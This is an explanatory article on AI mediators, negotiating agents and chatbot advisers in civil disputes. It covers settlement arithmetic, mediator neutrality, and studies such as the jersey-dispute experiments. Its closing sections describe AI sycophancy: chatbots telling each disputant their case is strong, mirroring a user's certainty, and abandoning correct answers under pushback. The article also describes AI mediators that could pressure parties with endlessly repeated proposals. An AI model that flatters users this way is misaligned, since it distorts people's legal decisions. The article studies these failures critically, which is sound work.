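# AI mediators and negotiators in civil disputes: sycophancy, bias, legal advice and oversight

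## How civil disputes are settled and where AI enters

A civil dispute is a disagreement about private rights and obligations, such as an unpaid invoice, a withheld tenancy deposit, a dismissal, an insurance claim or the division of a home after a divorce. A court can end it by ordering one side to pay or to do something, but most parties, or disputants (the people or organisations on each side), settle before a judge rules. People now use AI systems at that earlier stage. They ask chatbots whether they have a case, some use software that bargains with the other side for them, and a few services use an AI system as the mediator. How such a system can affect a disputant depends on which of these jobs it does and on who has the power to decide.

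### Who decides, and what binds

Suppose a supplier claims £10,000 from a customer who says the goods were faulty. The two can negotiate between themselves by exchanging offers. Nothing binds either of them until both agree, at which point they normally have a contract that a court will enforce. They can also bring in a mediator, a neutral third person who helps them look for terms but cannot impose any. A mediated settlement, like a negotiated one, binds them because both accepted it.

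In arbitration, the parties agree, often in a contract signed long before the dispute, that a private arbitrator will hear both sides and decide. The decision generally binds them and can be challenged only on narrow grounds. A court judgment is also binding, but it doesn't require the parties' agreement, so a supplier can sue a customer without the customer's consent.

A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk by asking questions, carrying messages and putting angry points more calmly. An evaluative mediator also assesses the case or proposes terms, for instance by telling the customer that a judge might well side with the supplier, or by suggesting £5,000. Either kind may hold confidential sessions with one party, called caucuses. The supplier might admit in a caucus that it badly needs cash by the end of the month, which it would never tell the customer.

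All of this rests on self-determination, the principle that the parties decide freely, and with adequate information, whether and on what terms to settle. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, is the main American statement of the principle. It describes a "voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices", and extends the principle to the choice of mediator, the design of the process and the right to walk out. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. The word "informed" makes them demanding, because a party who signs without pressure but relies on a false account of the law has not made an informed choice.

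### From web forms to language models

Software was used to settle disputes long before chatbots. Online dispute resolution, which uses communications technology to help parties resolve disputes, began in the mid-1990s with online shopping, where buyer and seller were far apart and the sums were too small for a court to be much use. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, credits eBay with the first such system. By 2014, eBay was handling over 90% of its 60 million yearly disputes with no human intervention, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024). Early systems, which could handle only information that fit their forms, also included programs for divorce. Family Winner computed a division of property from the values each spouse gave the items, while Split-Up compared 94 factors with the outcomes of past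 cases.

A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values. A developer trains it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word in a series. *AI and Online Dispute Resolution* (Rule, 2026) gives negotiators much the same explanation. Repeating the prediction produces whole pages, and further training turns the model into a chatbot that follows instructions. A disputant can therefore type their story in their own words and get fluent prose back, but the prediction step itself does not check that prose against the law or the facts.

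### Three roles for an AI system

An AI mediator works with all parties to a dispute and helps them reach their own agreement. One example is Adri, from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), the company relaunched Adri in January 2026 at $299 per mediation for two-party disputes under $25,000. Each party first chats privately with Adri, which writes a summary for the party to correct. After the two sides exchange summaries, Adri immediately proposes terms, so neither side has to make the first offer. The parties vote on the proposal and give Adri their reasons in confidence, and each sees only the other's vote. They can keep voting on new proposals or send each other direct offers, with a limit of 15 proposals over seven days.

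Adri is hard to classify as either facilitative or evaluative mediation. Its founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, says in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that Adri does no legal analysis. She has also held off building the case score that mediation providers keep asking for, because she does not want a party to rely on it as a guarantee of winning. But Adri proposes terms in the first round, which makes it evaluative by the definition above. A party without a lawyer may well take a mediator's figure as a view of what the case is worth, however the software arrived at it.

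AI mediators are still little used. The first version of Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, ran with no human involved, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a human somewhere in the process. Dyspute.ai now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose staff can read everything, including private feedback, and step in. By mid-2026 its pilots were only starting to produce case data. A British service, Simply Resolved, charges each side £25 for a chatbot named Molly that invites bids and urges the parties to move closer together. It had completed one full mediation when Legal Futures reported on it in *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service*.

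More than 17,000 separating couples have used amica, an Australian government-backed tool, since 2020, according to CBA National Magazine's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026). The count starts two years before ChatGPT's release, so it is poor evidence about mediation by chatbot. The same column argues for court-hosted AI mediation in Canada but concedes that no jurisdiction has yet built a system that would clear the backlog in family cases. Most of what people call AI mediation is still a human mediator with an AI assistant, according to *AI Mediation*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation.

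Far more people use a party-side adviser, an AI system that one disputant consults about the dispute. It is often a general chatbot, and the other side may not know about it. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among those aged 18 to 24, the share was 26%.

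Seventy-seven of the 233 chatbot users shared their conversations. One had heard from a bailiff over unpaid council tax at a former address, and wanted a script for the phone call. Another described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. Because people chose which chats to share, the collection shows what they ask better than how often they ask it. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

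Court files provide similar but noisier evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) that its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, against almost none in 2022. However, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers built a calibration to deal with that problem, and the figure of more than a third is an estimate based on it. The estimate also excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), so it does not cover suits much like the supplier's.

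Some party-side AI advisers also help conduct litigation. Garfield AI, an English law firm that works through an AI litigation assistant, pursues business debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used it to claim about £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business that had a traditional law firm throughout. Garfield helped with the letters before the claim, four witness statements and the trial bundles. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* reports that Wandsworth County Court awarded her the full sum on 14 May 2026, after a three-hour trial. Garfield reports more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

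A negotiating agent makes and answers offers for one disputant. A chatbot that drafts a letter for the supplier to send is still an adviser, because the supplier sends the offer. Mighty, a New York company, launched a negotiating agent in January 2026 for Americans injured in motor accidents. It gathers the police report and medical records, estimates what the claim is worth, sends the insurer a demand and negotiates. LawNext's *Can AI Agents Settle PI Cases?* (2026) reports that Mighty says it has settled "multiple cases" this way, and that testimonials on its website show settlements of $5,500 to $8,500.

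This evidence is thin, and all of it comes from the company. The incentives are also odd. The service is free, and Mighty earns money only when a user moves on to a lawyer in its network, so it earns nothing when its agent succeeds. *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Mighty's chief executive, Joshua Schwadron, as saying that insurers' replies often carry a notice that an AI agent may have generated them, though he gives no number. If he is right, software is already bargaining with software in some injury claims.

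Adri, an AI mediator, also drafts for one side when it rewrites a party's angry direct offer in a calmer tone.

### The boundary with AI arbitrators

In all three roles the parties can still say no, but they lose that power with an AI arbitrator because it decides the case. ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR, an AI arbitration platform for small disputes, in August, while the American Arbitration Association uses AI tools but leaves the final decision to human arbitrators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

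The boundary between mediation and arbitration depends on what the parties have agreed, and the same chatbot can be used for either. The Program on Negotiation describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept it to himself. He then asked both sides whether they would accept that unseen figure if they remained deadlocked, and they agreed, which made ChatGPT a sort of standby arbitrator. The prospect seems to have pushed the parties back to bargaining, and they settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000.

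### When a settlement is possible

In the example of the supplier and the customer, imagine that both put the supplier's chance of winning the whole £10,000 at 50%, with nothing if it loses, and that each side would pay £1,500 in legal costs whoever wins. Going to court is then worth £3,500 to the supplier, which is half of £10,000 minus £1,500. This is its reservation value, the worst settlement it would accept instead of going to court. The customer expects court to cost it £6,500 on average, made up of £5,000 for the claim and £1,500 in legal costs, so it will pay no more than that to settle. The bargaining zone, the range of settlements that both parties prefer to going to court, therefore runs from £3,500 to £6,500. Its width of £3,000 equals the combined legal costs they save by settling.

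The general condition takes a few lines. Let S be the sum claimed, p the claimant's estimate of its own chance of winning, and q the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let A be the claimant's costs and B the defendant's. The claimant accepts no less than pS − A. The defendant pays no more than qS + B. A bargaining zone exists when the first figure does not exceed the second:

pS − A ≤ qS + B

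which rearranges to

(p − q) × S ≤ A + B

In words, the gap between the two estimates, times the sum claimed, must not exceed the two sides' combined costs. (At exact equality the zone shrinks to a single figure, which leaves both parties indifferent between settling and suing.)

With £10,000 at stake and £3,000 in combined costs, the parties can disagree about the supplier's chance of winning by up to 30 percentage points and still settle. If each side moves only 16 points from where it started, so that the supplier puts its chance at 66% and the customer puts it at 34%, the supplier wants at least £5,100, the customer will pay at most £4,900, and they cannot settle. For a claim of £100,000 with the same costs, a disagreement of more than three points would prevent a settlement.

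Underestimating the chance of winning does not block a settlement, but it can lead to a bad one. A supplier who wrongly thinks its chance is 30% will take as little as £1,500. This widens the bargaining zone to £5,000, and the supplier is worse off if the customer finds out how little it would accept.

If the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the condition for settlement would become (p − q) × (S + A + B) ≤ A + B. If both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 50%, the settlement zone would still run from £3,500 to £6,500. But the largest gap between their estimates that still allowed a settlement would fall from 30 percentage points to about 23, because more money would depend on the result.

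This analysis assumes that the parties care only about the average result in money. Real parties may fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, want to keep a customer, or want a judge to hear their case, and each of these shifts a reservation value. Even when a bargaining zone exists, the parties may not settle. The supplier has an incentive to pretend it would never take less than £7,000, and the customer to pretend it would never pay more than £3,000. These bluffs can lead to impasse, where the negotiation ends without agreement, even though a settlement would have left the two sides £3,000 better off between them.

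Private sessions help with this. A mediator who hears in confidence that the supplier would accept as little as £3,500 and the customer would pay up to £6,500 knows before either of them that a deal is possible. The mediator can then propose £5,000, which splits the £3,000 saving evenly. A proposal of £4,000 would also leave both better off than going to court, and both might well accept it, though it gives the customer £2,500 of the saving and the supplier only £500. Neither party could tell from the settlement alone that the mediator had favoured the customer.

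## Neutrality and the parties' freedom to decide

A mediator who always proposed £4,000 in the supplier's dispute would favour the customer. But if the mediator gave both sides an equal hearing and had nothing to gain from the result, some people would still call them neutral. Mediators also use the word loosely, and their definitions do little to clarify it. Izumi notes in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) that fourteen of the fifteen mediators in one set of studies used the word "impartiality" to define neutrality.

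### Three senses of neutrality

The *Ethical Code of Conduct for Mediators* from Italy's Camera Arbitrale separates independence (no personal or business link with a party), impartiality (not favouring a party) and neutrality (no interest in the outcome). Izumi counts four elements. Most of these describe a person's relationships and state of mind, which are hard to check in software. Three properties are easier to check from outside: equal treatment in the process, no stake in the result, and proposed terms that favour neither party.

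Equal treatment concerns how the mediator runs the process. Under the European *Code of Conduct* for mediators, a mediator should serve all parties equally "with respect to the process of mediation". Under the Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator should explore accommodations when a party has trouble understanding the process or the options. Such a party may need more time, so equal treatment can't mean giving each party the same amount.

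Equal sessions can also hide unequal treatment. Izumi watched a small-claims mediation in Michigan in which a carpet cleaner wanted the unpaid half of a $1,000 bill, and a couple wanted their $500 deposit back because their flooded carpet had not dried. The cleaner blamed them for shutting the basement door. They said they had kept it open except while they were preparing food. Both sides got a joint session and a private one, but after the joint session the mediators remarked to each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open, and they never explored the question in the private sessions. (Izumi, who wondered whether race had played a part, was the only observer who did.)

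A mediator has a stake if the result can leave them better or worse off. They may have a stake in one side winning, for example through a business tie to the supplier, or in the parties settling at all, whatever the terms. Under the Model Standards, a mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement, a rule that Adri's flat $299 fee meets. One party may pay more than the other if the mediator stays impartial.

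However, the interests of the software's owner also matter to its neutrality. A retailer that runs an AI mediator for complaints about its own goods has a stake in one side. A court that runs one to clear its backlog has a stake in settlement, and under the Model Standards, pressure from court personnel must not undermine the parties' self-determination. A developer can create the same stake in settlement, even without a fee, by keeping whichever version of its system settles the most cases.

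A mediator's proposals tilt toward a party if their terms regularly give that party more than some baseline would, so judging tilt requires a baseline. One candidate is an even split of the saved legal costs, which puts the settlement at £5,000 in the supplier's dispute. But suppose the supplier wrongly puts its chance of winning at 30% and tells the mediator in confidence that it would take as little as £1,500. The midpoint between £1,500 and the customer's limit of £6,500 is £4,000, so a mediator who splits the difference gives the customer £1,000 because of the supplier's mistake. Starting from what a court would probably do corrects the mistake, but it requires the mediator to have a view of the law. The Model Standards ban favouritism but don't specify which of these baselines to use.

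Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold. The mediator who always proposes £4,000 fails only on tilt. A mediator who earns a bonus for each settlement might still hear both sides equally and propose exactly £5,000. A mediator with no bonus might also propose £5,000, but after spending the afternoon with the supplier and ten minutes with the customer. The Civil Mediation Council's draft *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026) adds that impartiality "should be seen to be maintained". This is hard to show for tilt, because the parties see only the proposals in their own dispute and can't detect a lean that would show up over a thousand disputes.

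### An offer far below what a court would award

Suppose a divorcing couple in the United States are dividing a house and a pension. The husband has a lawyer and the wife does not. He offers her $40,000, and she is about to accept because she believes the pension belongs to him alone. The mediator knows local family law and expects a court would award her about $150,000. Should a neutral mediator tell her?

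The argument for silence is that a warning would help only the wife. The husband came to a mediator, not to his wife's lawyer, and the warning could cost him $110,000. The mediator may also be wrong about the law. And the wife is entitled to accept a bad deal, since she may care more about ending the marriage than about the money.

The case for speaking is that she is giving up the pension because she misunderstands who owns it, so her decision is not an informed one. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), which the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) drew up with American family lawyers, now include a separate standard on informed decision-making and require the mediator to structure the process so that both parties have enough information to decide. When only one party has a lawyer in the room, the mediator should consider the imbalance and may pause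 the session, bring in someone to support the other party, or end the mediation. The mediator should also tell both parties that an independent lawyer should review any agreement before they sign it. If the mediator reasonably believes that the mediation is heading toward an unconscionable agreement, the mediator should suspend or end it.

The same standards let a mediator give information that they are qualified to give, but forbid legal advice. The mediator can tell both spouses that courts in their state usually treat a pension earned during the marriage as shared property, and then pause the mediation for a day so that the wife can see a lawyer. Telling her to hold out for $150,000 would be advice. It is hard to say exactly where the line between information and advice falls. The mediator also may not pass on what the husband said in a private session about how much he would really pay.

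This seems compatible with neutrality in all three senses, provided the mediator would do the same for the husband if he were about to sign away his pension by mistake. The husband loses a bargain that depended on his wife not knowing the law, but he can still refuse any terms he dislikes. If she hears the information, takes advice and still wants the $40,000, she can have it, unless the mediator thinks the deal is so one-sided as to be unconscionable.

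An AI mediator that does no legal analysis, such as Adri by its founder's account, would have no basis for a warning. A system that does analyse the law might give the wife a fluent but mistaken account of it, leaving her worse informed than before.

Another risk is that people who test AI mediators will reward silence. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, with human mediators on 50 disputes of four short messages each, written for the study. The researchers, who had no training in mediation, acted as the human mediators and also judged the messages, without knowing who had written each one. They rated GPT-4o's messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84% of the disputes. Impartiality was one of the criteria, but the judges assessed it only by saying which message seemed more impartial. The humans lost marks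 for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault.

In one of these disputes, party A asked party B to delete A's picture from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete the picture because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post another image that both of them would find funny. The judge preferred GPT-4o's message. The human was certainly heavy-handed and may have been wrong about the law. But if the human was right, A was in much the same position as the wife with the pension, and GPT-4o's message would not have told A that keeping the picture was illegal.

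### A test with human sellers

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, ran one of the few experiments in which people dealt with an AI mediator. They recruited 164 Americans online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered the jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

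Hale and Gratch had GPT-4o play every buyer because many human buyers never get angry, and disputes in the scenario tend to break down when the seller answers a buyer's anger with anger. This makes the disputes more heated, but it also means that no buyer had anything at stake.

Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were novices from the same recruitment website. For the AI mediator, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote a message. Human and AI mediators worked from nearly the same instructions, and both could see how much each side cared about each issue. Once the parties had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

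| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 26 (47.3%) | 29 (58.0%) | 32 (54.2%) |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | none |

The differences in impasse could easily be chance (p = .53, meaning gaps at least this large would occur more than half the time if mediation made no difference). There were too few disputes to tell whether the AI mediator helped. The counts fit anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points in impasse to a rise of about 11, compared with having no mediator.

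The AI mediator did better at calming people down. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the emotions in each seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. After a message from the AI mediator, the sellers' negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness together) fell on average from 0.24 to 0.18, and positive emotion (joy and compassion) rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after a human mediator's message, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. The evidence is stronger for negative emotion, where the three groups differed significantly (p = .01), than for positive emotion, where they did not (p = .11). The ratings are rough. When Hale and Gratch asked people to rate a sample of the same messages, the human ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58) but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

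They also looked at joint gains, which come from trading issues that matter more to one side than the other. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues before the dispute started, and scored points for what they got. The AI buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its bad review up. A seller might put 20 points on refusing the refund and 50 on getting that review removed. If the buyer gets the refund and the seller gets the review removed, the two sides score a total of 57 + 50 = 107 points on those issues. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, they score 20 + 14 = 34.

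Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades with a number they call integrative potential:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

b and s list the points that the buyer and the seller assign to each issue. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. IP is 0 when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and it approaches 1 as their priorities diverge.

As the room for trades grew, sellers with the AI mediator did increasingly well compared with sellers with a human one (p = .04). The same pattern fell just short of significance for both sides' combined points (p = .056) and was weaker for the buyer's points alone (p = .16). An impasse counted as zero points, so these figures mix how often the parties settled with how good their deals were. The analysis also leaves out sellers who had no mediator, so it can't show that the AI was better than having no mediator.

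Hale and Gratch did not test whether the terms favored the buyer or the seller. The stronger result for sellers does not show that the terms favored either side, because it concerns how sellers' points changed with the room for trades, not which side did better.

### When the mediator writes the terms

The AI mediator suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators did. A mediator could speak after every message from a party, and the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of those opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. At those rates, the AI would make about three suggestions in a dispute with eight messages, while a human would make about one in every two such disputes.

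The content also differed. One human mediator told the parties that they would both "have to make some compromises", while the AI wrote complete settlement proposals, one of which gave the parties two options. Under option A, the buyer would post a brief apology, and the seller would take down or update its review the same day and give a 20% store credit. Under option B, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the return shipping, and both would post neutral updates.

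Proposing terms like these makes a mediator evaluative, and Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally tend to mediate this way. They had instructed the mediators to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, so the AI tended to propose terms without explicit instructions to do so.

Both of the AI suggestions that Hale and Gratch print would have made the buyer pay for return shipping, which was not among the issues in the scenario. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, a court might well make the seller pay instead. Two messages are too few to show a general bias, but they show that a proposal can sound even-handed while assigning a cost to one party without drawing attention to it.

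A mediator can make proposals without taking away the parties' freedom to decide. AFCC's standards allow proposals and require the mediator to tell the parties that they may refuse any of them, including the mediator's own. But the standards also require the mediator to encourage the parties to generate options, which is harder when the mediator proposes a complete package after every second or third message. A party who is tired or unsure of the law may end up choosing between the mediator's packages when they would have preferred something else.

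The sellers in the experiment don't seem to have given in easily. Nearly half of those with an AI mediator reached an impasse, which cost them a bonus of up to $3. But it is much easier to walk away from a dispute over an imaginary jersey than from one over your own unpaid wages.

AFCC's standards also say that a mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement", without defining pressure. A reasonable test is whether the mediator gives the party a reason that would hold up if checked. Telling the supplier that a trial would cost it £1,500 whoever wins is fine if it's true. Inventing a deadline or exaggerating the risk of losing is pressure. So is repeating a rejected proposal until the supplier gives in, which is a particular worry with software because an AI mediator, unlike a human who gets tired and charges by the hour, can rephrase the same offer all night at almost no cost. Adri's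 cap of 15 proposals over seven days at least limits this.

Pressure can also turn a mediator's stake in settling into terms that favor one side, because a mediator who needs a deal on any terms will find it easiest to press whichever party gives way more readily. The human mediators in the jersey experiment had this kind of stake, since they earned a bonus only if the parties agreed. The bonus did grow with the joint gains, which would have discouraged careless deals. Under the Model Standards, real mediators should not accept such an arrangement.

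*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when parties are too willing to give way. In AgentMediation, a simulation based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, language models played the disputants and the mediator, and a language model judged the outcomes. With no special instructions, the disputants all accepted the final terms in 82% of cases, and their satisfaction averaged 54.8 out of 100. When Chen and colleagues told every disputant to put the other side's interests first, acceptance rose to 97% but satisfaction fell slightly, to 53.4. When every disputant was out to win, acceptance fell to 11%.

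Chen and colleagues call the 97% result "surface-level consensus", meaning that the parties agree outwardly but stay unhappy. One would expect the same of real people, but simulated disputants have nothing real to give up, and the satisfaction scores are not very reliable. The model judge's agreement with human experts about satisfaction was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

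Legal experts also compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that experts had written for the same disputes. They preferred the simulated mediator's opening statement of neutrality in five disputes and the human one in none. On awareness of fairness during the talks, they preferred the human version in five disputes and the simulated one in two. The rest were ties. These numbers are very small, but a mediator can declare its neutrality well without practising it well. The experts judged whether the solutions were legal and feasible, but not which side the terms favoured.

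### Does settling disputes well make an AI fit to mediate?

Losey, in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, concludes from the results of Tan and colleagues that the technology is "already good enough for use in online low-stakes disputes", although he also calls the absence of professional mediators a major limitation. There is a decent argument for his conclusion. For a claim of a few hundred pounds, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator is often no mediator at all. Human mediators aren't reliably neutral either, as the couple with the wet carpet found. Fair proposals are also of little use if the mediator can't get the parties to agree.

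The evidence that AI mediators can get people to agree is weaker than it looks, though. In an earlier project, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 crowdworkers to compare messages from GPT-4 and novice human mediators responding to recorded disputes between human buyers and sellers in the same jersey scenario. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's messages. In a second study, human novices mediated 98 live disputes between human buyers and sellers, and the researchers worked out afterwards when GPT-4o would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closer to GPT-4o's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

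The link between agreement and fewer impasses may partly reflect friendly disputes, in which the novice and GPT-4o would both stay silent. That counts as perfect agreement, but those disputes would probably have settled anyway. In a separate comparison of the reasons for stepping in, which excludes silent mediators, impasses were also less common when the novice and the model matched. This is still a correlation, and no disputant in either study dealt with an AI mediator. The disputants in the second study rated how fair the process felt, but Hale and colleagues did not measure whether the mediators or the terms favoured a side.

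Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, set a harder test. They built 40 disputes from real conflicts, and kept only those that simulated disputants had failed to resolve three times in a row without a mediator. They then tried eight language models as mediators. The mediators could not see the parties' private priorities, as they could in the jersey experiment. A language model played the disputants and the same model scored how far they agreed, with scores that tracked those of two human experts closely (a correlation of 0.82). The main result is what Yun and colleagues call consensus gain:

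consensus gain = 100 × (M − U) / (1 − U)

U is the level of agreement the disputants reach without a mediator, from 0 to 1, and M is the level they reach with one. If they reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 33, because the mediator closed a third of the remaining gap. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4, and the worst averaged 15.7. In legal disputes the range was wider, from 41.2 for GPT-5.4-mini to −1.2 for Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model that left the disputants very slightly further apart than they were without a mediator. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, so larger models may close more than a third of the gap.

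A better model could raise these scores without becoming any fairer, because M is 1 whenever the supplier and the customer fully agree, whether on £3,600 or £6,400. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they score only consensus, not procedural fairness or the parties' satisfaction.

Measuring satisfaction as well wouldn't fix the problem. A supplier that accepts £4,000 is £500 better off than if it had gone to court, and may be delighted with the mediator. If two AI mediators each settle 1,000 disputes like this one, the first always proposing £5,000 and the second always proposing £4,000, their settlement rates are identical and every party does better than it would have done in court. But compared with the first, the second mediator has moved £1 million from suppliers to customers, and nobody involved has any reason to complain. Trust is no better as a measure, so *Automated Mediator for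 Human Negotiation* (2026), in which 38 students prepared for a mock roommate conflict with an AI or human mediator and rated their trust in it, can't show whether the mediator was neutral either.

High settlement rates don't show that the parties chose freely, because a mediator can raise its rate by wearing people down as well as by accurately explaining the costs of a trial.

As a first check for bias toward one side, Hale and Gratch could use data they already have. They recorded the points each side scored in every dispute, so they could compare how the buyer and the seller divided the gains with an AI mediator, with a human one and with none. For a proper test, researchers would set a baseline in advance and record every proposal the mediator made, including those the parties rejected. Just before signing, they would also ask each party whether they knew they could refuse and what they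 thought a court would award. The wife who still believed that the pension was her husband's would get the last question wrong, even if she rated the mediator highly.

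## Sycophancy toward a disputant

A party's estimate of what a court would award depends partly on whom they have asked. Suppose the supplier and the customer each tell a chatbot their side of the story the night before the mediation and ask whether they will win. If it tells both that they have a strong case, they will arrive further apart than before, and each will think the other is being unreasonable.

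Sycophancy means agreeing with or favouring a person because they are the one using the system. Telling the supplier that it has a strong case isn't sycophantic if the chatbot would tell the customer the same thing about the supplier's case, even if it has misread the law. A swap test can check for sycophancy. It gives a system the same dispute with one feature exchanged between the parties, in this case who is asking, to see whether the answer changes.

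Testing a chatbot on only one side of a question can make ordinary agreement look like sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed 90% of the time when told that books are better than movies, but disagreed about as often when told the reverse, so it consistently favored books. On seven other topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with both stances, 93% of the time on average. It agreed with false statements about hard facts less than 6% of the time. If legal questions work the same way, a chatbot will be least likely to give way on matters like filing deadlines and most likely to give way on the sort of question people go to court over, such as whether goods were "reasonably" fit for use.

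### Empathy, advocacy and bias

A mediator can be kind to a party without agreeing with them. A mediator who tells a seller "Waiting four months for your money must have been stressful" acknowledges a feeling without judging whether the goods were faulty. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, faults earlier studies for failing to separate acknowledging feelings from endorsing an unsupported claim. As a rough check, the mediator can consider whether they could send the same message if the other party were reading it. The customer would probably accept that the wait was stressful, but not that the goods were obviously fine.

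Loyal advocacy can sound much more one-sided than this and still be honest. The supplier's lawyer may write to the customer that the claim is overwhelming, then tell the supplier that the odds are about even. A party-side adviser that drafts a fierce letter on request is doing the same job. It becomes sycophantic if the letter's tone carries over into what it tells the supplier about the chances of winning. This can easily happen with a chatbot because both tasks are often done in one conversation, and someone who has just read four paragraphs of argument on their own behalf may mistake them for an assessment.

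A chatbot is sycophantic if it favours whichever party is asking, siding with the landlord when the landlord asks and with the tenant when the tenant asks. It is biased if it favours a party because of some other feature that should not matter, for example if it favours landlords over tenants regardless of who asks.

An AI mediator complicates the definition because both parties are its users. In private sessions, it could tell the supplier that the invoice is solid and then tell the customer the same about the complaint. It would have misled both parties but still pass all three checks for neutrality, because it treated them equally, has no stake in the result and, if it then proposed £5,000, would be offering terms that don't favour either side.

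A timid party is also a hard case. If the supplier says it probably has no claim, agreeing would flatter its judgement, but disagreeing might flatter its self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a particular claim. In its example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's words but still affirms the user.

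*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several subtle forms of flattery. A chatbot may leave out a problem, such as the supplier's own late delivery, because raising it would be uncomfortable. It may match the user's certainty, giving a more confident answer to a supplier who writes "I'm obviously going to win" than to one who writes "do I have any chance?" It may also abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back without new facts.

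The same list includes the opposite error of hedging on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. A tenant whose landlord plainly broke the deposit rules gains nothing from hearing that there are two sides to every story. This error doesn't favour the user, so it falls outside the definition above, but developers could easily introduce it if they try to reduce sycophancy by making a chatbot sound more even-handed.

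### How training on approval produces it

Much of a model's sycophancy seems to come from training on preference data, which happens after the model has learned to predict the next word, rather than from next-word prediction alone. People (or other models) compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. If the people choosing like to hear that they are right, the model learns to tell them so, without anyone intending it.

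*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap in validation was only about one percentage point, but preferred answers were also more likely to avoid giving clear guidance (47% against 41%). These differences were all statistically significant but small, and the validating answers may have been better in other ways, so the evidence about the cause is only suggestive. Even a slight preference could matter, though, because training applies it repeatedly.

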